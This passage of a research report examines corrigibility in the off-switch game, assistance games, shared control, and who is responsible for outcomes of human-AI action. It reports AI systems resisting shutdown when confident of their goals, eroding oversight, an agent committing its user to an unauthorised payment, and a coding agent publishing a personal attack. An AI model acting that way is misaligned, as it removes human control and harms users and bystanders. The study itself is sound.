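Stuart Russell, who co-invented the assistance game, replied that if the AI began with a weak prior and converged gradually, it would still allow shutdown for the reasons in the original paper. He also argued that a method for learning human values is progress, much as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method might bring people closer to an AI that never needs stopping, but he saw no progress towards one that they could stop.

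The two sides are closer than they sound. If the AI's list of possible goals includes the right one, and its evidence leads it there, its refusal to shut down no longer harms the person by her own standards. The Arbital article itself grants that a prior which reliably led to the right values would be a solution. The paperclip AI is dangerous because the right goal was never on its list, which is the same problem Carey raises. Even when an AI reaches the right goal, though, it is less of an assistant. The human gets what she wants, but she no longer controls the AI because it no longer needs her decision.

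### What happens when the human's answer is unreliable

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines the proof's assumptions one at a time. In his example, adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first and obeying a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5, because Alice would refuse the booking in the 10% of cases where she would dislike it.

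Asking gains Rob only half a point, so he does better to book without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Her answer might mislead him because she is lying or unsure what she wants, or because he mishears her.

The 2016 paper already showed that deference fails with a bad enough human. Neth adds a distinction between deferring and learning. An AI like Rob always does at least as well with free information as without it, as long as it can decide for itself how to use it. Deferring gives Rob Alice's answer but takes away the option of booking after she says "no", so an incentive to listen to her doesn't guarantee an incentive to obey her. At a 2 per cent error rate, hearing her answer while keeping that option would be worth exactly 40 to Rob, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said.

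The AI may not even have an incentive to listen. The proof assumes that the AI maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. A designer might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to worst cases, and such an AI can rationally avoid information that might mislead it. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real system would at best approximate it. Neth argues that any doubt an AI has about its own updating can make it turn down free information in some situations.

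Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore an unreliable answer if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to make AI safe without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also argues that such failures may not be rare, because people send misleading signals all the time, and that a single failure could be irreversible. The numbers in his toy case show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they are little help in estimating how often a real assistant would refuse to defer.

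One response is to rank an AI's objectives in strict order instead of basing deference on uncertainty, as Nayebi does in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). His definition of an AI that accepts correction over many steps forbids it to disable, hide or press its own off switch. It also forbids any action expected to erode human control more than doing nothing would. The second rule matters for systems that could weaken oversight gradually without touching the switch.

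### An assistance game at a larger scale

For years researchers tested assistance games only on tiny problems, often with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. They each gain a point for every correct change and lose a point for every incorrect one, whichever of them makes it.

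An assistant trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its changes early in training were wrong. Even the best variant built only about 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded some variants only for the assistant's own blocks. They point out that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might then stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

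AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal from acting on that prediction. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the human will do next. During training, the program uses both to simulate possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. When working with the simulated human from the PPO tests, it built 27 per cent of the house.

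Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with assistants trained more like existing products. One learned to predict human building actions, roughly as code-completion tools predict code. They then trained that model further to imitate an expert human assistant, as developers do in an early stage of training chatbots. These are the results with a simulated human builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
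|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

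The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that assistance games are meant to replace. In that method, people rate an AI's responses and training favours the ones they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that it would be hard to apply here, because nobody can easily say whether a single step left is better than a step up. They see an advantage for assistance games in principle, because the score depends on the user's real goal and the assistant gains nothing by fooling her. For example, a coding assistant scored on hidden tests would have a reason to fix bugs that its user hadn't noticed.

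How well such an assistant works depends on its model of the human. Simulated builders trained to play near-optimally predicted real people's actions poorly. After three minutes, the simulated builders had finished about 80 per cent of a house, while real people had finished 25 per cent. The best assistants were trained with a simulated human that combined planning with imitation of real players, which is a problem for proofs that assume a rational human.

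The experiment shows that an AI can learn a complicated goal from someone's actions and be useful while it learns. It doesn't test whether the AI would accept shutdown, because the game has no off switch. The assistant built what it judged to be right without waiting for approval, and the player could undo it.

### When the two commands are blended

In the off-switch game, the AI carries out a plan after waiting only if it proposed the plan and the human allowed it. Many assistive robots work differently, by mixing the person's command with the machine's at every moment. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) gives the usual formula:

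executed command = (1 − a) × human's command + a × machine's command

Shared control can blend the person's input with the machine's, using a weight a. The person has full control when a = 0, and the machine does when a = 1. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), this kind of blending had become the de facto standard in shared control and was common in assistive wheelchairs.

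Suppose a wheelchair is heading towards a pillar. The user steers 30 degrees to the left to avoid it, while the machine has planned a path 30 degrees to the right. With a = 0.5, the executed command is 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 30 = 0, so the chair drives straight at the pillar. Neither the user nor the machine chose this path, so there is no good answer to who chose the means, unless it is the designer who set a to 0.5. Equal weights are plausible, since *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) used them for a mobile robot.

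More often, designers let the weight vary. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the machine's share rises with its confidence about what the user is trying to do, up to a limit of 0.8 so that she always keeps some control. At that limit, the wheelchair would turn 18 degrees to the right, opposite to the direction its user chose, although her input would still influence it.

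*BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when her command differs from the machine's, when she pushes harder or when the machine is uncertain. With the machine's share at 0.1, the chair would turn 24 degrees to the left, close to what she asked for. The system changes this share gradually so that she can react, which means she doesn't get control back instantly. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice trained a robot arm's controller to give the human more authority at decision points, such as an obstacle with a path on either side. In tests with simulated human operators, blended control outperformed direct control.

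Another approach avoids averaging. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) calls it policy shaping. The machine takes the human's command into account when it chooses an action, and the robot receives only the machine's choice. A wheelchair built this way could pick one side of the pillar and commit to it. The machine would steer, using the user's joystick input as evidence about where she wants to go, much as a machine in an assistance game uses the human's actions.

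## Whether the human and the assistant act together

The wheelchair and its user both affect where the chair goes, but that isn't enough to say they act together, since a slope in the floor affects it too. Philosophers use the term joint action for two or more agents doing something together rather than just side by side. If a person and her AI act together, she may have to answer for the outcome as the senior member of a team, whereas if she only uses the AI, she answers for it more as she would for a power tool or a working dog.

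Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that people and their automated cars act together. He is responding to Sparrow and others, who infer a responsibility gap from the assumption that a machine acts on its own, outside anyone's control. Nyholm replies that unpredictability isn't enough to create a gap. We can sensibly hold someone responsible for the harm done by a dangerous device she knowingly uses, even if it runs on a randomising algorithm and she can't predict or fully control it. A gap would also require the machine to be an independent agent of some sort, so Nyholm asks what sort of agent an automated car is.

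### Nyholm's ladder of agency

Nyholm sorts agents by the functions they can perform. He describes four forms of agency, each of which an agent may have only within a limited domain such as traffic:

- **Basic agency** means pursuing a goal on the basis of representations of one's surroundings. His example, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a simple robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
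- **Principled agency** means pursuing a goal within rules, as a footballer does when she tries to score without breaking the rules of the game.
- **Supervised and deferential agency** adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches and can stop the agent or take over.
- **Responsible agency** requires the ability to understand criticism, and to respond by defending what one did or by changing it. A responsible agent can stand her ground, because she and her critics owe each other reasons and can't simply give each other orders.

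An automated car has basic agency because it finds its way using sensors and an internal model of the road, and principled agency because it keeps to the traffic rules. Its agency is also supervised, because the person in the seat or the engineers who update its software can stop or correct it. But it can't discuss the reasons for what it does or take responsibility for it, so Nyholm denies that it is a responsible agent. He compares it to a small child who follows her parents' rules but can't yet debate them. A car with a chatbot on board could now give reasons on request, so responsible agency probably needs a stricter test than that.

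Whether a supervised agent is collaborating with its supervisor depends on who set the goal. When a child plays with her toys while her parents watch, she is acting individually, because the game was her idea. When a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car's passenger decides to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers set the car's safety goals. Nyholm concludes that the car serves other people's goals under their authority, and so collaborates with them.

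Responsibility in such a collaboration doesn't depend on who does most of the work. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult is the only fully responsible agent of the two and started and managed the robbery.

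### Finding the responsible human

Nyholm based his models for cars on two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible".

In Nyholm's version of the Tesla case, a person supervises the car and would take over if necessary, so she is the one responsible. In his version of the Google case, the car's makers monitor how it drives and update it until it drives as they think it should, so they are the main people responsible. Likewise, he holds that commanders who set a military robot's goals, and would stop using it if it failed them, are responsible for what it does. If engineers also keep adjusting the robot to suit the commanders, we should ask which of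 these humans is *most* responsible.

He offers five questions for finding that person, here in the version for cars:

1. Who is supervising and controlling the car?
2. Who can start it, take over or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
4. Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least in broad terms?

Ownership and people's roles matter too, he adds, because not all responsibility depends on direct control.

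For the driver at the foggy junction, the answers are mixed. She supervises the car, and only she can stop it. The maker understands the detector and chose how sensitive it is. She is in the best position to watch the road, but she can't see the other car, which is why she has a detector. Nyholm doesn't explain how to weigh one answer against another.

He also accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine and couldn't stop it. But he doesn't think such cases should determine what we say about machines we can stop and update.

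### What acting together requires

In a 2020 reply, the philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts that current AI has supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in each case, including the bank robbery. But he denies that an agent and its supervisor act together just because one supervises the other.

The course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory Köhler relies on. When you walk with a friend, the two of you share an intention to walk together, which you don't share with a stranger who happens to be walking beside you. Köhler takes philosophers to agree that joint action requires a shared intention, although they disagree about what a shared intention is.

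Two of the leading accounts exclude machines immediately. For Margaret Gilbert, a shared intention involves commitments that put the parties under obligations to each other, and only agents with the capacities of moral agents can have obligations. John Searle treats "we intend" as a basic biological state. Köhler therefore uses Bratman's account, which gives Nyholm the best chance. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains acting together mainly through the same capacity for planning that lets one person organise her own activities over time. On his account, two agents share an intention to do something if:

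1. each intends that the two of them do it;
2. each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together;
3. all of this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Köhler applies these conditions to Nyholm's supervised car. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, and the car may have the goal of reaching her address. The car would do its job just as well if neither intended that *they* drive home, so the first condition can fail, and when it does, the other two fail with it.

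The warning system at the junction does even worse. A friend in the passenger seat who watches for traffic from the right makes a useful comparison:

| Condition | Driver and friend | Driver and warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that the two of them cross safely | Both do | The driver intends to cross safely; the system has at most the goal of signalling when something approaches |
| Each relies on both intentions and on plans that fit together | The friend watches so that the driver can brake in time, and the driver counts on that | The driver may plan to brake if the wheel vibrates; the system has no plan for the two of them |
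| Common knowledge | They can settle it in a sentence | The driver knows that the system is on; the system has no beliefs about what she intends |

The friend and the system might give the same warning at the same moment. The friend also only gives advice, so only giving advice isn't what disqualifies the system.

Nyholm could object that Bratman's theory describes equals, while his own account concerns hierarchies. Köhler answers with Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory, in which one party has authority and the other intends to adopt the first party's orders as part of its own plans. Shapiro's version still requires a shared intention, so the supervised car still doesn't meet the conditions. Köhler claims only that supervised agency doesn't guarantee these conditions and that most uses of AI don't need them, not that no AI could ever meet them.

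Not everyone accepts his starting point. Salomone-Sehr argues that people act together if their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps explain why they conform, even without a shared intention. By that standard, a user and a coding agent who agree on a plan and then work through it seem to be acting together, regardless of what, if anything, the agent intends. This undermines Köhler's claim of common ground, but it doesn't rescue Nyholm's argument, because a supervisor can watch an agent work without following any plan herself.

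*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further and argues that a human and a machine can form a genuine collective agent if their goals align, their functions complement each other and they interact stably. These conditions seem too easy to meet, since a driver and the warning system she uses every day might well meet all three even though the system isn't aware that she exists.

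Miller (2025) takes a stricter view in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*. He thinks joint action requires an end that each party has only because the others have it too. Two soldiers who fire at the same drone don't yet have a collective end in his sense, because either could destroy it alone and would try to. The driver resembles the soldiers, because she would try to avoid the other car whether or not her assistant was on.

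Two robots lifting a piano onto a truck come closer to acting together, since each needs the other and adjusts to what the other does. Miller calls this a "joint doing", not a joint action, because robots have no beliefs or intentions and their programmers chose their function. A human and a robot could work together in a similar way, but Miller denies that robots can take part in morally significant joint action, because they can't recognise rights or duties. The piano case is also a poor model for a person in charge of her assistant, because neither robot directs the other or merely assists it.

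Others object to the word "collaboration". A summary on the website of CASSIS (2023), a research centre at the University of Bonn, argues that the word implies parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and fake peers. Nyholm explicitly describes the collaborations as unequal, so this objection applies more to his choice of word than to his argument.

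### Using an agent as an instrument

If driver and car don't act together, Köhler needs another explanation of why the driver is responsible. He argues that she is using the car as an instrument, and that an instrument can be an agent, as when people ride horses, guard property with dogs or keep cats to control mice. A dog that searches luggage for drugs closely resembles the driver's warning system, because the dog only signals and its handler decides whether to open the bag.

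The trainer of a working dog must prepare it properly for its job, make sure its handler can control it, and tell the handler about the risks. The handler must know those risks and protect bystanders. According to Köhler, designers and users of AI have the same kinds of duties but must meet stricter standards, because they have more control over an AI than anyone has over a dog.

He argues that it makes no moral difference whether the instrument is an agent. If someone can reach her goal with either a dog or an indeterministic machine, and each has a 5 per cent chance of harming a bystander, she seems equally responsible for the risk whichever she chooses.

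One objection is that users and designers can't foresee what a learning system will do. Köhler distinguishes two cases. In the first, nobody can predict the system's behaviour at all. That is harmless in a chess program, but choosing such an unpredictable armed robot would be reckless, and whoever chose it would be responsible for the result. In the second, more common case, the system is reliable but nobody can rule out a rare failure. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, he would call the harm an accident for which nobody is responsible. He sees no responsibility gap here because nobody *ought* to be responsible.

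On this view, the case of Matthias's learning vehicle falling into a hole is much like that of the older vehicle falling into one in the sandstorm. Sparrow's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Köhler can reply that deploying such a weapon would itself be reckless. Wood (2024) makes the related argument that one or more humans will almost always be responsible for the decision to deploy "autonomous" weapons and for what follows.

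Köhler's most damaging point may be that Nyholm's five questions are the same ones we would ask about an accident with an instrument. None of them is about whether the human and the machine share an intention or a plan, so the idea of collaboration does little to help us identify who is responsible. Köhler even reads the bank robbery as a case in which the adult uses the child as an instrument. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since a child has goals of her own and her interests matter morally.

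### Several humans and one machine

Roos de Jong agrees with Nyholm that automated cars don't act independently of people, but she thinks his questions can still leave it unclear who is responsible. One person may be able to stop the car, while a second can update it, a third is best placed to watch it, and a fourth has the preferences it follows.

Nyholm describes an owner who sends her car to the grocery store while the manufacturer determines how it drives there. The car collaborates with each of them, but they don't collaborate with each other, and their interests may conflict. De Jong supposes that the car crashes halfway because it is in the wrong place at the wrong time. Should we blame the owner, who chose the destination, or the people behind the navigation software? Nyholm calls such questions very difficult and leaves them open.

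De Jong connects this with what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a fitting target. A rule could make the manufacturer answer for every crash, as a commander answers for her troops, but that might be unfair if the company could hardly have anticipated the crash. De Jong also sees problems with spreading the blame among everyone involved, because the portions must add up to an appropriate total and someone must trace who did what among many firms with no clear hierarchy.

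The worry about the total depends on the doubtful assumption that each harm carries a fixed amount of blame. Two people who commit a murder together, for example, don't each get half the blame. Tracing who did what is a more serious problem, and Köhler's account makes it somewhat easier because it doesn't require anyone to identify a team or its leader. Each person has her own duties, and an owner who ignored a safety recall neglected hers whatever the manufacturer did. But if everyone met their duties, Köhler would call the crash an accident. The gap de Jong has in mind is that the victim's family might still want someone to blame, even if the crash is called an accident.

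### Partners with unequal abilities

Anna Strasser thinks some machines are neither tools nor full partners. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby reject Searle's biological requirement because agency could exist in more than one kind of body. They also reject Donald Davidson's view that an agent can have intentions only as part of a large, coherent web of beliefs. Young children do things with other people even though they don't seem to have such a web, which they presumably acquire gradually. Strasser and Wilby therefore propose a minimal kind of joint action with different requirements for the human and the machine.

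Under Bratman's theory, two cooks making hollandaise sauce aren't collaborating if one of them is working at gunpoint, because both must intend the result. Strasser and Wilby recognise the difficulty this creates for AI. It isn't clear that any existing AI can intend a result in this sense, since its designer or user specifies the goal. But an AI may be so good at choosing means that the human can leave that choice entirely to it. Strasser and Wilby suggest treating the machine as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. In this report's terms, such an assistant has a lot of latitude over means and none over the final goal.

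They then allow that the machine may bear some moral responsibility within a limited domain. In other work, Strasser starts from cases where adults and children do something together. People hold the adults more responsible, partly because adults foresee more and have more ways to intervene. But some machines process more data than people and react faster, and their users often can't predict them. Judged by those abilities alone, the machine is sometimes more like the adult. Strasser imagines a driving lesson in which an assistance system replaces the instructor. A human instructor would normally bear more responsibility than the learner, because the instructor can step in when the learner can't cope.

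This wouldn't make what happens at the foggy junction a shared act. Strasser treats following advice from navigation software as tool use, because the person makes the final decision and the software has no obvious way to intervene. The same seems true of a vibrating steering wheel. Her argument applies better to systems that share control of the movement.

Even there, the argument looks weak where it assumes that if a driver is partly excused, something else must take the rest of the blame. If lightning dazzles her, she has an excuse, but nobody blames the lightning. Speed and data give a machine more influence over the outcome, but they don't show that it understands why the outcome matters.

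Strasser also raises the problem that nobody knows how to punish a machine, and she suggests liability insurance as a temporary solution. Insurance would settle who pays but not who deserves blame. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports that people in Longin and colleagues' study strongly perceived AI assistants as tools but still held them partly responsible.

### Cases on which the accounts come apart

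Nyholm and Köhler agree about the supervising driver unless we consider how careful she was. Suppose she watched the road, knew the car's limits and was ready to take over, but a hidden fault made the car swerve too suddenly for her to react. On Nyholm's model, she is responsible because she was the active supervisor, unless responsibility shifts to the makers under his other questions. On Köhler's account, she did what the user of an instrument should do, so nobody is responsible if the makers also took due care.

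*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) uses Bratman's conditions to work out where recent incidents with software agents went wrong. Yao doesn't think that current AI meets the conditions, but argues that agents create a "functional illusion" of cooperation by adjusting to feedback and breaking a goal into steps. As a result, users trust them more and check them less.

In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

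Nyholm has a reason to hold Heyneman responsible, because Heyneman set the goal the agent was serving. But Heyneman was asleep and so wasn't supervising the agent, which counts against holding him responsible. Yao finds that Heyneman's plan and the agent's never fitted together, because Heyneman's specified only the result he wanted and the agent chose how to get it. For Köhler, the main questions are whether it was careless to let the agent negotiate overnight without a spending limit, and whether its makers should have built one in. If the makers had assured Heyneman that the agent never agreed to payments, he might be blameless even though he set the goal.

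The contrast is sharper in a case from February 2026, when the maintainer of a software project reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog about its work, and hadn't read the post before it appeared. If the operator never asked for an attack, the agent was more like the child who starts her own game than the child who rakes leaves. Nobody was watching it either. The argument from collaboration therefore gives little reason to hold the operator responsible for the post, although Nyholm's remarks about ownership and roles might provide one.

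On Köhler's account, operators are responsible because they are inattentive, much like someone who lets an untrained dog off its lead in a park. The more freedom people give their agents, the more often they will be absent when something goes wrong, so an account that counts absence against the user seems the better guide.

The instrument account is harder to apply to an AI that shapes what its user thinks. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) contrasts a journalist who uses AI to brainstorm headlines with one who adopts the AI's framing of the facts before any editor has verified it. The second journalist may remain formally responsible for a judgement that came largely from the AI. Köhler could still blame her for failing to check. But the AI has also supplied an interpretation of what she finds, whereas a dog that signals at a suitcase leaves its handler to work out what is inside.

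## Calculating each party's share in the outcome

A journalist who adopts an AI's framing still writes the article herself, and a doctor who nearly always follows her software still decides about every biopsy. They clearly have the authority to decide, but how much they contribute to the result is much harder to determine. Some researchers have tried to calculate this, mostly starting from causal responsibility, the part someone played in bringing about an outcome, though they tend to end up drawing conclusions about blame.

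### The uncertainty a machine leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate the human's share from how uncertain the outcome remains once we know the machine's part in it:

human's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, Y is the machine's output, and H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. In the full model, Y covers everything the machine sensed, inferred and chose. For a system that only classifies or recommends, Y can be just its answer.

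Suppose a system says "stop" or "go" equally often. If the user always obeys, we know what she did as soon as we know what the system said, so her share is 0. Now suppose she departs from it 10 per cent of the time, at random. She still stops on half of all occasions, so H(Z) is 1 bit. But when the system says "stop", we can be only 90 per cent sure that she stopped, which leaves 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore about 0.47. Other habits give these results:

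| How often the user departs from the system | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 2% of the time | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The measure captures influence only in the sense of how far the outcome varies independently of the machine, and it doesn't assess the user's judgement. A user who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets full responsibility, while one who always does the opposite of what it recommends gets none. The two doctors discussed earlier each rejected 20 of 1,000 recommendations, one by spotting the errors and the other at random. Both score 0.14 if the software recommends for and against a biopsy equally often and their rejections are split evenly between the two.

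A doctor can score 0 even if the software doesn't influence her. If she and the software both read every scan perfectly, its output predicts all her decisions, although she would have made the same ones without it. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the human's "unique" contribution, and here she adds nothing that the software doesn't also supply.

The model's main prediction is that a person's share in the outcome falls as the machine's ability rises relative to hers. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, with an operator who has her own information and makes the final decision. They assume that she wants the same results as the weapon's designers and makes the best possible use of its advice. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share is below 20 per cent. If it is less than a third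 as good, she is almost fully responsible. When the two are equally good, her share is roughly 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because poor advice gives her little reason to change her mind.

In this model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she vetoes it, since she decides either way. That result depends on leaving out time, because a veto is worth much less to someone who has only two seconds to use it.

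Douer and Meyer acknowledge that omission and several others. The calculation needs stable probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply while a user is still learning or getting tired. Someone also has to know those probabilities or estimate them from a long record. And the result is an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine who was responsible for a particular accident.

### Two experiments with rectangles

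*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people take the share that the model predicts. Participants played factory quality inspectors who accepted or rejected a rectangle on each trial. Defective rectangles tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the rectangle.

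The first experiment had 60 students. Douer and Meyer made the task hard for half of them and easier for the rest by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and another that classified 87 per cent correctly. In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One of these systems was extremely cautious, flagging nearly every defective item but also 65 per cent of the good ones.

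Douer and Meyer compared three figures. The theoretical share is what an ideal user would have. The measured share comes from applying the same formula to what participants did in their last 50 trials with each system. The third figure is felt responsibility, for which participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on themselves rather than the system.

| Participant's task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
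|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate but very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six conditions, the theoretical and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, which shows that they rose and fell together but not that they matched. In both experiments, people with the hard task and an accurate system took more than three times their predicted share. They overrated their own ability, and in the first experiment their extra influence made the results worse, because they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the light.

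As predicted, participants relied far less on the cautious system than on the other accurate system, because the cautious system's priorities differed from their own.

Felt responsibility correlated strongly with the measured share (0.94), but further analysis suggested that this feeling depended more on how good people thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. The questions were about reliance, not about whether participants would blame themselves for a mistake. Participants also answered a separate question about whether a human who uses such a system "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with the hard task and the accurate system gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, although their ideal share was only 12 per cent.

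Most participants were engineering students who learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out or never find out.

### An operator with a share of zero

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that floods the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 tank sensors fails and signals that a full tank is empty.

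These alerts are right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the chance that the tank is empty is about 99.8 per cent. Leaving the control room to check costs an average of 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right, while flushing a full tank costs 5,040. Checking a suspicious alert therefore costs about 748 shekels on average, and flushing costs about 11. The best policy is always to obey the alert, so the operator's share in the outcome is 0.

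Douer and colleagues then described a fictional incident to five employees. An operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was out of the room at the time. Of the five employees, the control-room operator thought his fictional colleague had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four, a supervisor, a production worker and two managers, thought the colleague had acted wrongly and held him fully or almost fully responsible.

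Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. But the supervisor had a point. He said that the operator could have called him back to ask, an option missing from the calculation, which includes only flushing the tank or going to look inside. This alert was also much more suspicious than the average one, because a full tank lasts about four hours. Finally, the employees were judging a single decision, while a share of 0 describes the policy of always obeying.

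*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposed two measures of human responsibility for single events. One compares what the person should have believed, given all her information, with what she would have believed using only the machine's information and using only her own. It is 0 if her own information made no difference, 1 if the machine's made none, and 0.5 if both pointed to the same conclusion.

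Their other measure scores how reasonable the action was. The best available action scores 1, and the score falls exponentially the worse an action is compared with the best one. In the dairy, this would at least focus the disagreement between the supervisor and the operator on what the operator knew and which options he had.

### Whether asking the human would have helped

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) start from the individual error. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each part of a process depends on the others. With it, they can change one part and work out what would have happened. In their main set-up, an AI decides alone when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a human. They compare this with a system in which the human decides everything.

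The extra risk of error is the degree of blame for using the AI at all. Qi and colleagues reduce that blame if the AI makes decisions cheaper, so an employer who saves enough money gets a discount on its mistakes. For a particular error, they ask whether the human would have made it too:

- If she would have got the case right, the error was **avoidable**. The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking are responsible.
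- If she would have got it wrong as well, the error was **inevitable**. She is responsible if the AI passed her the case. Otherwise, the AI and the designer are.

Qi and colleagues admit that part of this may seem counterintuitive. They hold the AI responsible for not asking the human even if she would have made the same mistake and asking her would have changed nothing. They defend this with a standard of what a responsible AI ought to do, which includes always considering whether a human could help. That duty may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from their causal model.

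One test of the rule used chest X-rays, with a simple neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the human doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable errors, so the rule assigns 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and its designer, including 83 that would have happened anyway.

In Qi and colleagues' other test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays. The resulting grades matched the reference grades with a score of 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the researchers put the blame at 0.522. But the reference grades came from human graders, so the human system would have scored 1 however badly the people graded.

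The rule is hardest to accept when the assistant gives advice. Suppose the AI passes a scan to a doctor along with its own wrong guess, and she follows the guess. If she would have missed the tumour on her own, the error is inevitable and she is responsible. If she would have spotted it on her own, the error is avoidable, so the AI and its designer are responsible. The better doctor is therefore not responsible for abandoning a correct diagnosis because of the AI's guess, while the weaker one is responsible for failing at something she couldn't do. The X-ray test couldn't reveal this problem unless the network that stood in for the doctor could change its answer in response to the other network's guess.

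### Predicting whom people hold responsible

Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work, so their method doesn't cover a trip on which control passes between the human and the AI. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied such trips in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, but they wanted to predict whom people hold responsible, whether or not those judgments are right.

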